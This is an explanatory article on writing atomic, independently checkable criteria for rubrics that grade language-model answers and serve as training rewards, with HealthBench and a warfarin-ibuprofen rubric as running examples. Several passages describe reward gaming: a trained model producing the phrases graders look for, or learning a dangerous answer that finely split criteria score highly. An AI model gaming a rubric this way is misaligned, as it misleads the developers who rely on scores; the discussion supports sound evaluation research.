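# Atomic and Independently Checkable Criteria in Grading Rubrics for AI

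## How a rubric turns an answer into a score or a reward

A rubric is a list of written criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and projects, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces their spread from education into the testing and training of language models. Developers use rubrics when no simple program can check an answer. A program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result, but a patient's question about a medicine has many good answers, so there is no single result to compare against. The older method for such questions is holistic scoring, in which someone gives the answer a single overall mark or picks the better of two answers. An overall mark of 6 out of 10 doesn't show why the answer lost 4 points.

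Each item of a rubric is a criterion, a short statement that is either true or false of the answer. A grader reads the answer and gives a verdict on each criterion, usually "met" or "unmet". The grader can be a person, but large tests need tens of thousands of verdicts, so developers mostly use another language model. They send it instructions, the conversation, the answer and the criterion, and it returns the verdict. Each criterion has a weight, the number of points it is worth.

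### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average:

**s = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights**

A met criterion counts as 1 and an unmet one as 0. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score s between 0 and 1, which puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the formula. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that already add up to 1, which gives the same score without the division.

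Suppose a user with back pain takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. The user is frightened of doing something dangerous. In *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, Britain's NHS advises patients to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it, to check any new medicine with a doctor or pharmacist, and to use paracetamol at the lowest dose that controls the pain. A study described in the European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers* found 1.79 times as much bleeding among people who took ibuprofen with a blood thinner as among people on a blood thinner alone.

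A rubric for this question might have four criteria. Suppose the chatbot replies that it understands the user's worry and that asking first was sensible. It also says that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely for someone on warfarin, and that the user should speak to a pharmacist before taking any.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | met | 4 |
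| B. Advises asking the prescriber or pharmacist first | 3 | met | 3 |
| C. Names paracetamol as a safer alternative | 2 | unmet | 0 |
| D. Is appropriately empathetic | 1 | met | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | 8 |

The score is 8/10, or 0.8. A second answer that names paracetamol but leaves out the bleeding risk meets B, C and D and scores 0.6. With equal weights, both answers would score 0.75, and the rubric would no longer separate an answer with the warning from one without it. Yang and colleagues give a more extreme example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France, with a heading and a friendly closing, outscores a correct one because the equally weighted style criteria outnumber the one for correctness.

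Weights do not remove every problem of this kind. An answer that meets only A and B scores 0.7, and so does an answer that meets A, C and D but never tells the user to consult anyone. *ExecRubrics* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that each criterion contributes to the sum independently of the others. Meeting B therefore adds three points whatever else the answer contains.

Grading A is also very different from grading D. For A, the grader looks for a statement about ibuprofen, warfarin and bleeding. Two graders who disagree can usually settle the matter by pointing to the statement or to where it should be. For D, the grader has to judge the reply as a whole. One reader may find its kind opening warm and another may find it formulaic, and a kind opening may not seem kind if a curt list of warnings follows it. Because D includes the word "appropriately", the grader also has to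 decide how much empathy this user needs.

The usual advice to rubric authors is to make each criterion atomic, meaning that it tests exactly one thing, and checkable by itself. A seems to fit that advice, but D doesn't seem to. It is unclear whether a grader can reach a sound verdict on D from only the conversation and that one line, or whether the verdict would change if the grader saw A, B and C in the same request. Graders might agree more often if an author broke D into smaller pieces such as "acknowledges that the user is afraid", but it isn't obvious that the pieces together would still measure empathy. A model trained on these ten points might become more careful and kinder, or it might just learn to produce the sentences that graders look for.

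### HealthBench, the standard real case

Most of the research on these questions uses HealthBench, a test of medical conversation that OpenAI released in May 2025. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely used health benchmark and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all report results on it when they document new models. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model being tested has to answer. The comparison of medical benchmarks in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries. Language models generated most of the conversations, and people trying to make a chatbot fail supplied others.

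The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, groups the criteria by what they examine. Completeness accounts for 39 percent, accuracy for 33 percent, context awareness for 16 percent, communication quality for 8 percent and instruction following for 4 percent. Criteria like A are therefore common, while the category closest to D is small.

HealthBench's own grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It grades each criterion of each conversation in a separate request, so a full test of one model takes tens of thousands of requests. Flathers and colleagues reprint the prompt, which contains the conversation, the answer and a single criterion. The grader must return a short explanation followed by true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them to be marked true, but it need not mention every example introduced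 by "such as", "for example" or "including". Small differences in wording can therefore change the verdict. Under these instructions, an answer that recommends a heat pad fails "names paracetamol as a safer alternative" but could well pass "names a safer alternative, such as paracetamol".

Criteria in HealthBench can also carry negative points, for faults such as inaccuracy or excessive length. The grader returns true if the fault is present, so a good answer collects "false" on these items. The scoring rule changes slightly to make room for penalties:

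**score = sum of (points × verdict) / sum of the positive points**

Suppose the warfarin rubric had a fifth criterion, worth −5, for telling the user that ibuprofen is safe. A kind reply that makes this mistake but suggests talking to the pharmacist would earn 3 + 1 − 5 = −1 point out of 10, a score of −0.1. HealthBench allows negative scores on single conversations and limits only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. An empty reply can also score below zero because, although it contains no factual errors, it can meet a negative criterion that describes an omission. When Claude Opus 5 refused to answer some mental health questions, Flathers and colleagues graded the empty replies like any others, and one scored −0.340.

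A good answer can get a low rubric score, because the score measures how much of a list of criteria the answer covers. A busy expert who writes three good sentences will leave much of the list uncovered. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who wrote HealthBench answers without help from AI. On Zheng and colleagues' Chinese benchmark, where each case has 30 criteria, answers by hospital physicians met about 10 on average.

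The score also depends on which model grades the answers. Flathers and colleagues had three language models grade the same answers from 20 chatbots. The graders ranked the chatbots almost identically but differed in strictness. The overall mean score was 0.524, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.077 above it while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.045 below it. On this evidence, it is reasonably safe to compare two chatbots' scores only if they come from the same grader.

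To test how far GPT-4.1 could be trusted as a grader, HealthBench's developers collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians and compared the model's verdicts with them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which reanalyzed the data, reports a macro F1 of 0.709. The F1 for a verdict combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve the verdict it catches. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "unmet", and a perfect score is 1. This average penalizes a grader that gives the same verdict every time. Physicians marked 77 percent of the items as met, so a grader that always said "met" would match them 77 percent of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

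Borgohain and Mariathas also report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with both figures between 55 and 75 percent. This is good evidence that the model can stand in for a physician as a grader, but weaker evidence that its verdicts are right, because the physicians themselves disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. The comparison also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations. It excluded the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations, which would include most criteria like A.

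### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. With a rubric, the number is the weighted sum. If four answers to the warfarin question score 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, and a common type of algorithm pushes the model toward the two answers above the average and away from the two below it. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). Because the model learns only from the score, training doesn't reward good qualities that no criterion covers, and it does reward the model whenever the grader makes a mistake in its favor.

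When HealthBench appeared in May 2025, rubrics were used mainly to test finished models. By July, Gunjal and colleagues were using them as rewards for medical and scientific questions, and within about a year there was enough of this work for researchers to publish surveys of it.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Much of the evidence about criteria comes from measuring agreement between two people, between a person and a model, or between two runs of the same model under different conditions. Researchers mostly use three measures of agreement, which can give very different impressions of the same data.

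Suppose two graders each mark five answers to the warfarin question against four criteria, so each gives 20 verdicts. They agree on "met" for 12 and on "unmet" for 4. They disagree on the other 4, and each grader marks two of those "met".

Raw agreement is the share of identical verdicts, here 16 out of 20, or 0.80.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for luck. Each grader said "met" on 14 of 20 items, a rate of 0.7. Two graders who handed out verdicts at random at that rate would both say "met" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say "unmet" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree 58 percent of the time without reading anything. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the real graders covered:

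**kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

This gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Exact match over a whole rubric is the share of answers on which the graders agree about every criterion. It depends on how the disagreements are spread across answers. With five answers, exact match is 0.20 if the four disagreements fall in four different answers and 0.80 if they all fall in the same one. Raw agreement and kappa are the same in both cases. Exact match also ignores weights, so a disagreement on D counts as much as one on A, even though D moves the score by 0.1 and A by 0.4.

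Correcting for chance matters a good deal in HealthBench. The physicians were unanimous on 77.5 percent of cases, but they said "met" 77 percent of the time, and at that rate they would agree on about 65 percent by chance alone. Kappa is roughly 0.36 if every case is treated as though two physicians had graded it.

Exact match can be low even when raw agreement and kappa are high. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on HealthBench criteria when it grades them one at a time and when it grades the whole list in one request. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, raw agreement between the two methods was 0.887 and kappa was 0.775. Exact match was 0.36, so at least one verdict changed in nearly two thirds of the conversations.

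## What makes a criterion atomic

A rubric author who wants each criterion to test one thing must first decide what counts as one thing. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that a criterion "should evaluate exactly one distinct aspect", a rule that at least one other team has since reused. The rule comes from a list of authoring rules used to prompt GPT-4.1, which wrote the rubrics that served as rewards in training. The paper adds that an author can break up most bundled criteria that contain the word "and".

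Zhang and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires an answer to identify George Washington as the first U.S. president and to mention that he served two terms. An answer that identifies Washington but omits the two terms fails this criterion and gets no credit for the part it has right. They split the criterion into two, one for each fact, so that the same answer meets one of them.

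Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, gave almost the same rules to native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, who wrote rubrics about their own dialects and cultures. The rule on splitting was stricter, and these experts had to split every criterion that combined conditions with "and". The paper's reason is that splitting guarantees an unambiguous pass or fail. That reason is weak. Under HealthBench's rule that an answer must satisfy every part, the Washington criterion would get a definite verdict without being split, and graders can disagree about "is polite" even though it contains no "and". A bundled criterion does lose partial credit and the information about which fact was missing.

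### From survey questions to checklists

Survey designers knew about this problem long before anyone graded language models. Suppose a clinic asks patients "Are the staff friendly and the opening hours convenient?" and leaves one box for the answer. A patient who likes the staff but not the hours can't report that. Survey researchers call this a double-barreled question. Looking for the word "and" finds many of these questions, but some good questions contain it too.

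In 2024 several groups brought the idea into the testing of language models. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) credit InFoBench, a test of instruction following, with proposing to break complex instructions into yes/no questions. CheckEval did something similar for broad qualities of a text, such as coherence, and TICK had a language model write a new checklist for each instruction. Chen and colleagues put TICK and HealthBench in the same class of "atomic" rubrics, in which the grader decides whether a minimal statement holds, not how much of some quality the answer has. A yes/no format alone doesn't make a criterion atomic, though, since the bundled Washington criterion also gets a yes/no verdict.

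### Three tests that can disagree

An author who calls a criterion atomic may have any of three tests in mind:

- Grammatical: the criterion does not contain the word "and".
- Logical: no part of the criterion can be true of an answer while another part is false.
- Diagnostic: an "unmet" verdict is enough to show what went wrong.

*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, uses a version of the logical test in which a response can't be both right and wrong under the same criterion. The bundled Washington criterion fails all three tests and its two halves pass them, which may be why authors seldom distinguish between the tests.

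The grammatical test, which looks for the word "and", is the easiest to apply and the least reliable. The authoring rules of *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, reject a criterion that covers both the name of the Greek god of war and his parentage. They approve splitting it in two, with the second criterion being that Ares is the son of Zeus and Hera. That criterion still contains "and", and an answer that names Zeus but not Hera is half right. The test also misses bundles that don't use the word. "Does not recommend ibuprofen or naproxen" has two requirements, because the answer has to avoid both drugs.

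In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) report that 58.9 percent of the 16,702 criteria in LiveMedBench, a medical test, contain an "and" or an "or". From a sample, they estimate that only 7 to 19 percent actually bundle separate requirements. The range is wide because the two language models that checked a set of suspected bundles disagreed. One accepted 27 percent of them and the other accepted 73 percent.

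Some common types of criterion are harder to classify:

| Criterion | Grammatical | Logical | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names any of these three people | pass | disputed | pass |
| Lists exactly three examples | pass | fail | fail |
| If the user is pregnant, warns against ibuprofen | pass | pass | pass |
| Does not recommend ibuprofen | pass | pass | pass |
| Gives the correct dose | pass | fail | fail |

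It makes more sense to apply the logical test to requirements than to every item in a list. A criterion is then compound if it contains several requirements and an answer could meet one while failing another. For example, the rules in *Chasing the Tail* allow a criterion that an answer meets by naming any of the three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. An answer can name Ferenc Krausz without naming Anne L'Huillier, so the criterion would fail a test applied to each name. But the names are alternative ways of meeting one requirement, so the criterion is atomic. Splitting it into three would give a correct answer to "Name a 2023 physics laureate" only a third of the points. Dixit and Hosseini instead count "at least one of the following" as a bundle, which affects how to read their results.

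The same rules give "exactly three examples" as a model of a specific criterion. Strictly, it is compound, because it combines "at least three" with "at most three", and an "unmet" verdict doesn't show whether the answer had two examples or nine. But splitting it would be a mistake, because every answer would meet at least one of the two pieces. With equal weights, even an empty answer would get half the points.

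The pregnancy criterion puts only one requirement on the answer, because its condition concerns the user. But graders may disagree when the user isn't pregnant. One may return "met" because the condition doesn't apply, which gives the answer points it did nothing to earn, while another may return "unmet" because the answer contains no warning. An author writing for a single conversation can avoid this by checking the condition in advance and including the plain criterion "warns against ibuprofen" only when the user is pregnant.

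A criterion can pass all three tests and still not be worth having. "Does not recommend ibuprofen" passes them, but an empty answer meets it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and revises rubrics automatically, and its prompts give conflicting guidance on such criteria. The writing guide encourages "does not" criteria for mistakes that a model is likely to make. A later prompt flags them for removal because an empty response passes them, except where safety requires the prohibition.

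The criterion "Gives the correct dose" is compound even though it has no conjunction. A dose has an amount, an interval, and often a daily maximum. An answer can give the right number of milligrams but tell the user to take them twice as often as is safe. An "unmet" verdict won't show which part was wrong, but splitting the criterion could give that answer half the credit, which few doctors would want.

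### What bundling costs

Suppose we merge criteria A and B of the warfarin rubric, worth 4 and 3 points, into one criterion worth 7: "Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding and advises asking the prescriber or pharmacist first." An answer that gives the warning but not the advice used to earn 4 points. It now earns 0, the same as an answer that contains neither. A developer who reads only the score can't tell the two answers apart, and training on that score treats them the same. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists non-atomic criteria as a rubric fault because they prevent consistent partial credit.

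Dixit and Hosseini measured the effect on real rubrics from HealthBench Professional, a related test with 525 clinician conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. They replaced each criterion containing "all of the following" or "at least one of the following", worth P points, with N separate criteria worth P/N points each. The same grader then marked the same answers again. Splitting an "all of" criterion should raise scores, because an answer can now earn part of the points. Splitting an "at least one of" criterion should lower them, because one item no longer earns everything. If the grader had only become stricter or more lenient between rounds, both sets of scores would have shifted in the same direction.

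As predicted, in conversations that contained a split criterion, separating the "all of" lists raised scores by 18.9 points out of 100. Separating the "at least one of" lists lowered them by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on which models wrote and graded the answers. The effect on the whole benchmark was much smaller. When Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle and used the same grader for six models, average scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

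The effect was smaller or reversed on other tests. On LiveMedBench, scores on the affected cases changed by less than one point. On MentalHealthBench, splitting raised most models' scores because about half of its "at least one of" criteria are penalties. An answer with one of three listed faults receives the full penalty under the original criterion and a third of it after the split.

The experiment shows that grouping requirements differently changes scores, but not which grouping gives the better score. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be exactly what a physician intended, and that finding out would take clinicians' judgments, which they didn't collect. They still advise benchmark authors to write bundled requirements as separate items. This advice is usually reasonable for "all of" lists, but it goes beyond their evidence for "at least one of" lists, since a physician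 who would accept any of three painkillers doesn't want the chatbot to recommend all three.

Their study also suggests that atomicity is hard to recognize. When five language models looked for non-atomic criteria in HealthBench Professional, the share they flagged ranged from 11.4 to 29.6 percent. For this and the other faults on their list, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.08 to 0.30. Models that graded answers against these criteria agreed far more, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion seems easier for a model than deciding whether the criterion tests one thing.

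### Where to stop dividing

If bundling throws away credit, it might seem that smaller criteria are always better. But there is no obvious point at which division ends. Criterion A, the bleeding warning, involves two drugs, an effect and a direction, and a careful author might want the severity too. Suppose the author replaces A with five pieces worth 0.8 points each:

- names warfarin
- names ibuprofen
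- mentions bleeding
- describes a risk as raised
- describes a risk as serious

Each piece passes the three tests and is easier to check than A, but problems arise when a grader applies the pieces to actual answers.

| Answer | Points under A | Points under the five pieces |
|---|---|---|
| "That combination can make you bleed more easily." | 4 | 1.6 |
| "Ibuprofen lowers the risk of bleeding from warfarin." | 0 | 2.4 |
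| "Warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, but you can safely add ibuprofen." | 0 | 4 |

The correct answer gets the lowest score, and the most dangerous one gets full marks. Criterion A is about a relation between the two drugs that none of the pieces covers. The author could rewrite the fourth piece as "says that ibuprofen raises the bleeding risk of someone on warfarin", but that would repeat A, and the other pieces would then mostly give credit again for words that A already requires.

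The Washington split doesn't have this problem, because an answer that meets both of its pieces must also meet the original criterion. Rubric authors can test other splits the same way. If an answer could meet every piece and still fail the original, the split has divided a single claim.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns against the same result in its authoring rules. A rubric must not merely check whether the answer mentions A and B. It should also check how the elements work together and whether the links between them hold. Zhang and colleagues also call a rubric bad if all its criteria have the form "the response mentions A". Their list therefore contains both the rule that pushes authors toward small criteria and a warning about the kind of rubric that rule can produce.

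A split can pass the check and still be a bad idea. Tkachenko and colleagues would divide a criterion about the Greek alphabet in two, one for including the alphabet and one for stating that it has 24 letters. But they keep the longitude and latitude of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo in one criterion, because a longitude is not much use without a latitude. Splitting that criterion would pass the check, since an answer with both numbers right meets the original. However, an answer with only the longitude would get half credit for placing the palace somewhere on a line from pole to pole, which is far less than half as useful as giving its location. The weighted sum treats the pieces as independent, even though almost all the value here comes from having both. The correct dose is a similar case.

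Systems that generate rubrics automatically need a rule that a computer can apply to decide when to stop dividing criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a rubric as a tree, starting from overall quality and dividing each branch until it is "sufficiently atomic and independently assessable". Applying this rule still requires a way to decide what counts as sufficient.

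In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) decide whether to divide a criterion by counting how many sample answers meet it. They collect eight answers and divide any criterion that more than two meet, reasoning that a criterion many answers meet is too broad to tell them apart. They set the process to stop once the system has rejected 15 proposed criteria. The division rule is easy to apply, but it measures how well a criterion separates the sample answers, not whether the criterion tests one thing. It would divide criterion A if three of the eight answers contained the bleeding warning, but it would leave a badly bundled criterion whole if no answer met it.

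### Maximum viable atomicity

Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI use the term "maximum viable atomicity" for splitting criteria only down to the smallest meaningful unit. They applied it to ComplexConstraints, a set of difficult instructions with 10 to 40 criteria each, used for both testing and training.

They argue that "applied literally, atomicity degrades the signal," where atomicity is the standard advice that a criterion should test one thing. By their account, criteria that each cover a meaningful unit keep test scores in line with the quality of the answer. In training, the choice of unit determines whether a model moves toward correct answers or toward superficially similar ones that are confidently wrong. They give no example, but the warfarin answers in the table above fit the description. Training on the five pieces would give a model an incentive to produce the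 third answer.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it relies mostly on the word "meaningful", which Mehta and colleagues don't define. What counts as meaningful depends on the question. A latitude alone is nearly useless to someone looking for the Imperial Palace, but it is enough to work out how long the days are in Tokyo. A rule based only on the criterion's text couldn't distinguish the two cases.

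In practice, the people who write the rubrics decide what counts as atomic. For ComplexConstraints, a domain expert drafted the criteria, a second expert reviewed them, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. This is probably the best arrangement available, since these people know what the user needs. But it means "smallest meaningful unit" describes expert judgment more than a test that another team could apply and get the same result.

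ComplexConstraints also checked each criterion against a language model grader. The model had to agree with a human's grade of a reference answer, and its verdict had to flip when the answer was edited so that the correct verdict flipped. This is a good way to find ambiguous wording, but it wouldn't catch a criterion that is too small. For example, "Names ibuprofen" would pass easily, because a grader can hardly get it wrong.

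Mehta and colleagues assert that literal atomicity does harm, but they didn't compare rubrics that differed only in how finely they were divided. They report that training on ComplexConstraints improved a model, but those rubrics also reflect their other design choices, and they leave open which choices drove the wider gains. A direct test would take the same questions and answers, write the rubric at several levels of division with the same total weight for each topic, and see which version's scores best match experts' rankings of the answers. The experiment by Dixit and Hosseini has the first half of this design but lacks the expert rankings. For now, the case for maximum viable atomicity rests on examples in which smaller pieces clearly reward the wrong answer. Such examples are easy to construct, and they show that the problem can occur but not how often it occurs in real rubrics.

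### Atomic does not mean verifiable

Being atomic and being easy to check are separate properties, although authors often write as if the first guaranteed the second. A criterion is verifiable if a grader can reach a verdict by locating something in the answer and comparing it with a stated standard. It is a judgment criterion if the grader has to weigh the answer as a whole. Both verifiable and judgment criteria can be atomic or compound.

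| | Verifiable | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | Is appropriately empathetic |
| Compound | Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding and names paracetamol as a safer alternative | Is clear and concise |

The example in the bottom right comes from *PReMISE* (2026), which describes a method for checking rubrics before use. It defines an atomic criterion as one that measures "a single behavioral dimension", so "clear AND concise" fails because a text can be clear but long-winded. Its checklist has a separate item for whether different judges would apply a criterion consistently. *Beyond Fluency* also requires every criterion to be atomic, and records in a separate field whether each one has a clear right answer or needs judgment. Mehta and colleagues label each of their atomic criteria as objective or subjective.

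"Is appropriately empathetic" belongs in the top row because it names one quality. It passes the logical test but fails the diagnostic one, since an "unmet" verdict could mean that the reply was cold, that it was gushing, or that its sympathy came at the wrong moment. Empathy arguably has parts of its own, such as noticing fear and responding to it, which is some reason to call the criterion a bundle. But an author who listed those parts would face the same difficulty as with the five pieces of criterion A, because a reply could contain them all and still not be empathetic.

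Splitting a compound criterion makes it atomic, but the parts may still require judgment. If a rubric author splits "is clear and concise" into two criteria, a grader who was unsure about the original will probably be unsure about both. To remove the need for judgment, the author has to replace the quality with a feature a grader can point to. *GIM* recommends this in its rules, and changes "clearly formatted to be easy to read" to "uses a bullet-point list". Graders will agree about whether an answer uses bullet points, but a bulleted answer can still be hard to read.

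## What a grader must know to check one criterion alone

A grader can check "uses a bullet-point list" by looking at the answer and nothing else. Most criteria need more than that. To check "gives the correct dose", the grader has to know the dose, which may depend on a weight or an age that appears only in the question. When rubric guides ask for criteria that a grader can check alone, or without context, they may mean any of four things:

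- without outside knowledge, such as what the correct dose is
- without the user's question
- without the rest of the answer, once the grader has found a sentence that seems to match
- without the other criteria in the rubric

A criterion can require one of these without requiring another. Criterion A of the warfarin rubric states the medical fact, so the grader doesn't need to know pharmacology, but they still need to read the whole answer. Other criteria in the same request can also change the verdict on a criterion, even when its wording doesn't refer to them.

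### Outside knowledge

A grader can easily check the criterion "Mentions the capital city of Canada" only if it knows the capital. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules for writing criteria, the criterion should instead read "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". This version is self-contained, meaning its text includes all the outside information a grader needs to check it. Another rule covers facts a grader might have to look up, under which a criterion that accepts any of the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics must list all three names.

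If the criterion contains the answer, the grader only has to compare two pieces of text. Mehta and colleagues also advise including the answer, so that the grader verifies a fact instead of recalling it. A cheaper model can then do the grading. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to apply the rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite extreme, "include all relevant clinical facts", which a grader could apply only by knowing every such fact.

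The rule matters most when graders know little about the subject. The native speakers who worked with Abdoli and colleagues wrote a rubric for a question about what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes. The nicknames come from the notes' colors, red and green, and the rubric gives the Arabic words. One model answered with a word that Iraqis use for 250 dinars. A grader without local knowledge could easily have accepted it, but the rubric lists this mistake and deducts points for it.

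The same rubric asks for authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing, but no author can put a native speaker's sense of what sounds right into one line. Abdoli and colleagues argue that a grader can't fairly assess a criterion that relies on cultural knowledge unless the author spells that knowledge out. All five language models they used as graders differed more from the experts' scores on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. This fits the argument but doesn't isolate the cause, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways and only one expert graded each answer.

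Writing the correct answer into the criterion also moves the risk of error from the grader to the criterion's author. If the author believes that Canada's capital is Toronto, the grader marks every correct answer wrong, and a model trained on the criterion learns the mistake. A grader that knows the right answer may not help, because it may be told to treat the criteria as the sole standard, as in the scoring prompt for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

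An incomplete key causes errors that are harder to notice. If the author leaves Anne L'Huillier off the list of laureates, an answer that names her fails, while the rest of the rubric works as usual. A closed list is safe for the laureates because there were exactly three. For "names a safer painkiller", the author may not think of every acceptable drug, so the open wording that HealthBench allows ("such as paracetamol") is a better choice.

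Rubric writers tend to discover that an answer key is too narrow when they read answers they hadn't expected. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise its rubrics after comparing pairs of answers, then had a language model sort the revisions by type. On health questions, 5.6 percent of revisions broadened a criterion to accept several approaches, and 0.9 percent corrected errors or aligned a criterion with the intended standard. These percentages don't measure how many of the original criteria were too narrow or wrong, because they are shares of the revisions.

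Yu and colleagues try to catch bad keys earlier. Several models each draft a rubric, and another model merges the drafts, keeps the items found in most of them and checks the reference values. Where a trusted answer exists, the drafting model must also confirm that the answer meets every essential criterion. This check can detect a key that contradicts the trusted answer, but it can't detect an error in the trusted answer itself.

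### The user's question

Skalnes and colleagues contrast their criterion about clinical facts with a more specific one, "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg". If the criterion asked for "the right dose for this user", the grader would have to look up the weight in the conversation. Because it states the weight but not the dose, the grader doesn't need to see the question but still needs to know the right dose. A grader who misremembers it could pass a dangerous answer. The rubric's author could prevent this by adding the maximum dose in milligrams.

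Many systems show the grader the question. HealthBench's grader receives the whole conversation, and Zhang and colleagues' grader receives the user's prompt. Showing the question lets rubric authors keep criteria short, but it can't fix a criterion whose author misread the question.

Mehta and colleagues describe a user who wants to get better at Spanish but is clearly not a beginner, because the user also gives a fluent summary of a Spanish-language article about economics. If the rubric writer takes the request literally, the rubric will reward lists of beginner vocabulary. The criterion "Provides a list of common Spanish words" would be atomic and easy to check, but even a grader that saw the whole question would have to mark it as met by such a list. The rubric would then give points to the answer that helps this user least. A model trained on this rubric learns to respond to the literal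 request and ignore the evidence about what the user needs.

To remedy this, Mehta and colleagues have rubric writers read several models' answers, restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and then write the criteria based on that restatement. For the Spanish learner, a writer might ask for "practice suited to someone who can already discuss economics in Spanish". This criterion includes the question's context, though a grader still has to use some judgment about what is suitable.

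A grader can check a criterion without seeing the question, or even the picture the question is about, if the criterion includes all the necessary context. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, August 2026) trains a model to answer questions about charts, diagrams, documents and photographs. The grader, Qwen3-VL-235B, can process images, but it is given the answer and one criterion without the image.

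The grader only has to compare one text with another, because Gemini 3 Pro has already put the relevant details of the image into the criteria. Gemini receives the image, the question and a reference answer, and writes about seven criteria for each of roughly 50,000 questions. Its instructions require every criterion to be a statement that a non-expert could mark true or false without outside context. If a criterion depends on the image, it must state the relevant numbers, words or objects. For example, "Clearly states what the chart shows" is unacceptable, while a criterion saying that the chart shows revenue rising by 80 percent in February is fine. The instructions also forbid "gives the correct answer" and ask for wording such as "States the answer is 42".

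Tian and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that any mistake Gemini makes in describing the image carries over into the reward. If Gemini misreads 80 percent as 30, the grader can't notice. If an answer mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, a grader with the image could penalize the error, but a grader with only the text can do so only if a criterion covers it. The rubrics do include criteria for likely mistakes, and making one of these mistakes can cancel an answer's other credit, but the criteria can't anticipate every detail an answer might invent.

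### The rest of the answer

Many criteria begin with "mentions" or "says", which invites the grader to search for a matching sentence and stop. Consider this reply to the warfarin question:

> Ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin. That warning is for people who take it every day, though, so you can safely take a few tablets this week.

The first sentence meets criterion A almost word for word, but the second withdraws the warning for this user, who will probably take the tablets. A grader could defend either verdict under the wording "mentions that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding". The rubric writer can remove the ambiguity by basing the criterion on what the answer as a whole tells the user, as in "warns this user that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises their risk of bleeding". The grader can still check this criterion without referring to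 any other, but has to read the answer to the end.

Some developers ask the grader to cite its evidence. In one version of the V-Rubrics training, the grader returns the sentence of the answer that supports its verdict, so a person can easily audit a "met" verdict by reading that sentence. This wouldn't reveal the problem in the warfarin reply, because the quoted sentence is accurate and the problem is in the next one.

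Fact-checking researchers met a related difficulty when they began splitting texts into pieces. FActScore, a 2023 method for measuring how much of a long text is true, breaks a text such as a biography written by a language model into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. Tian and colleagues list FActScore among the work that motivated splitting answers into checkable units.

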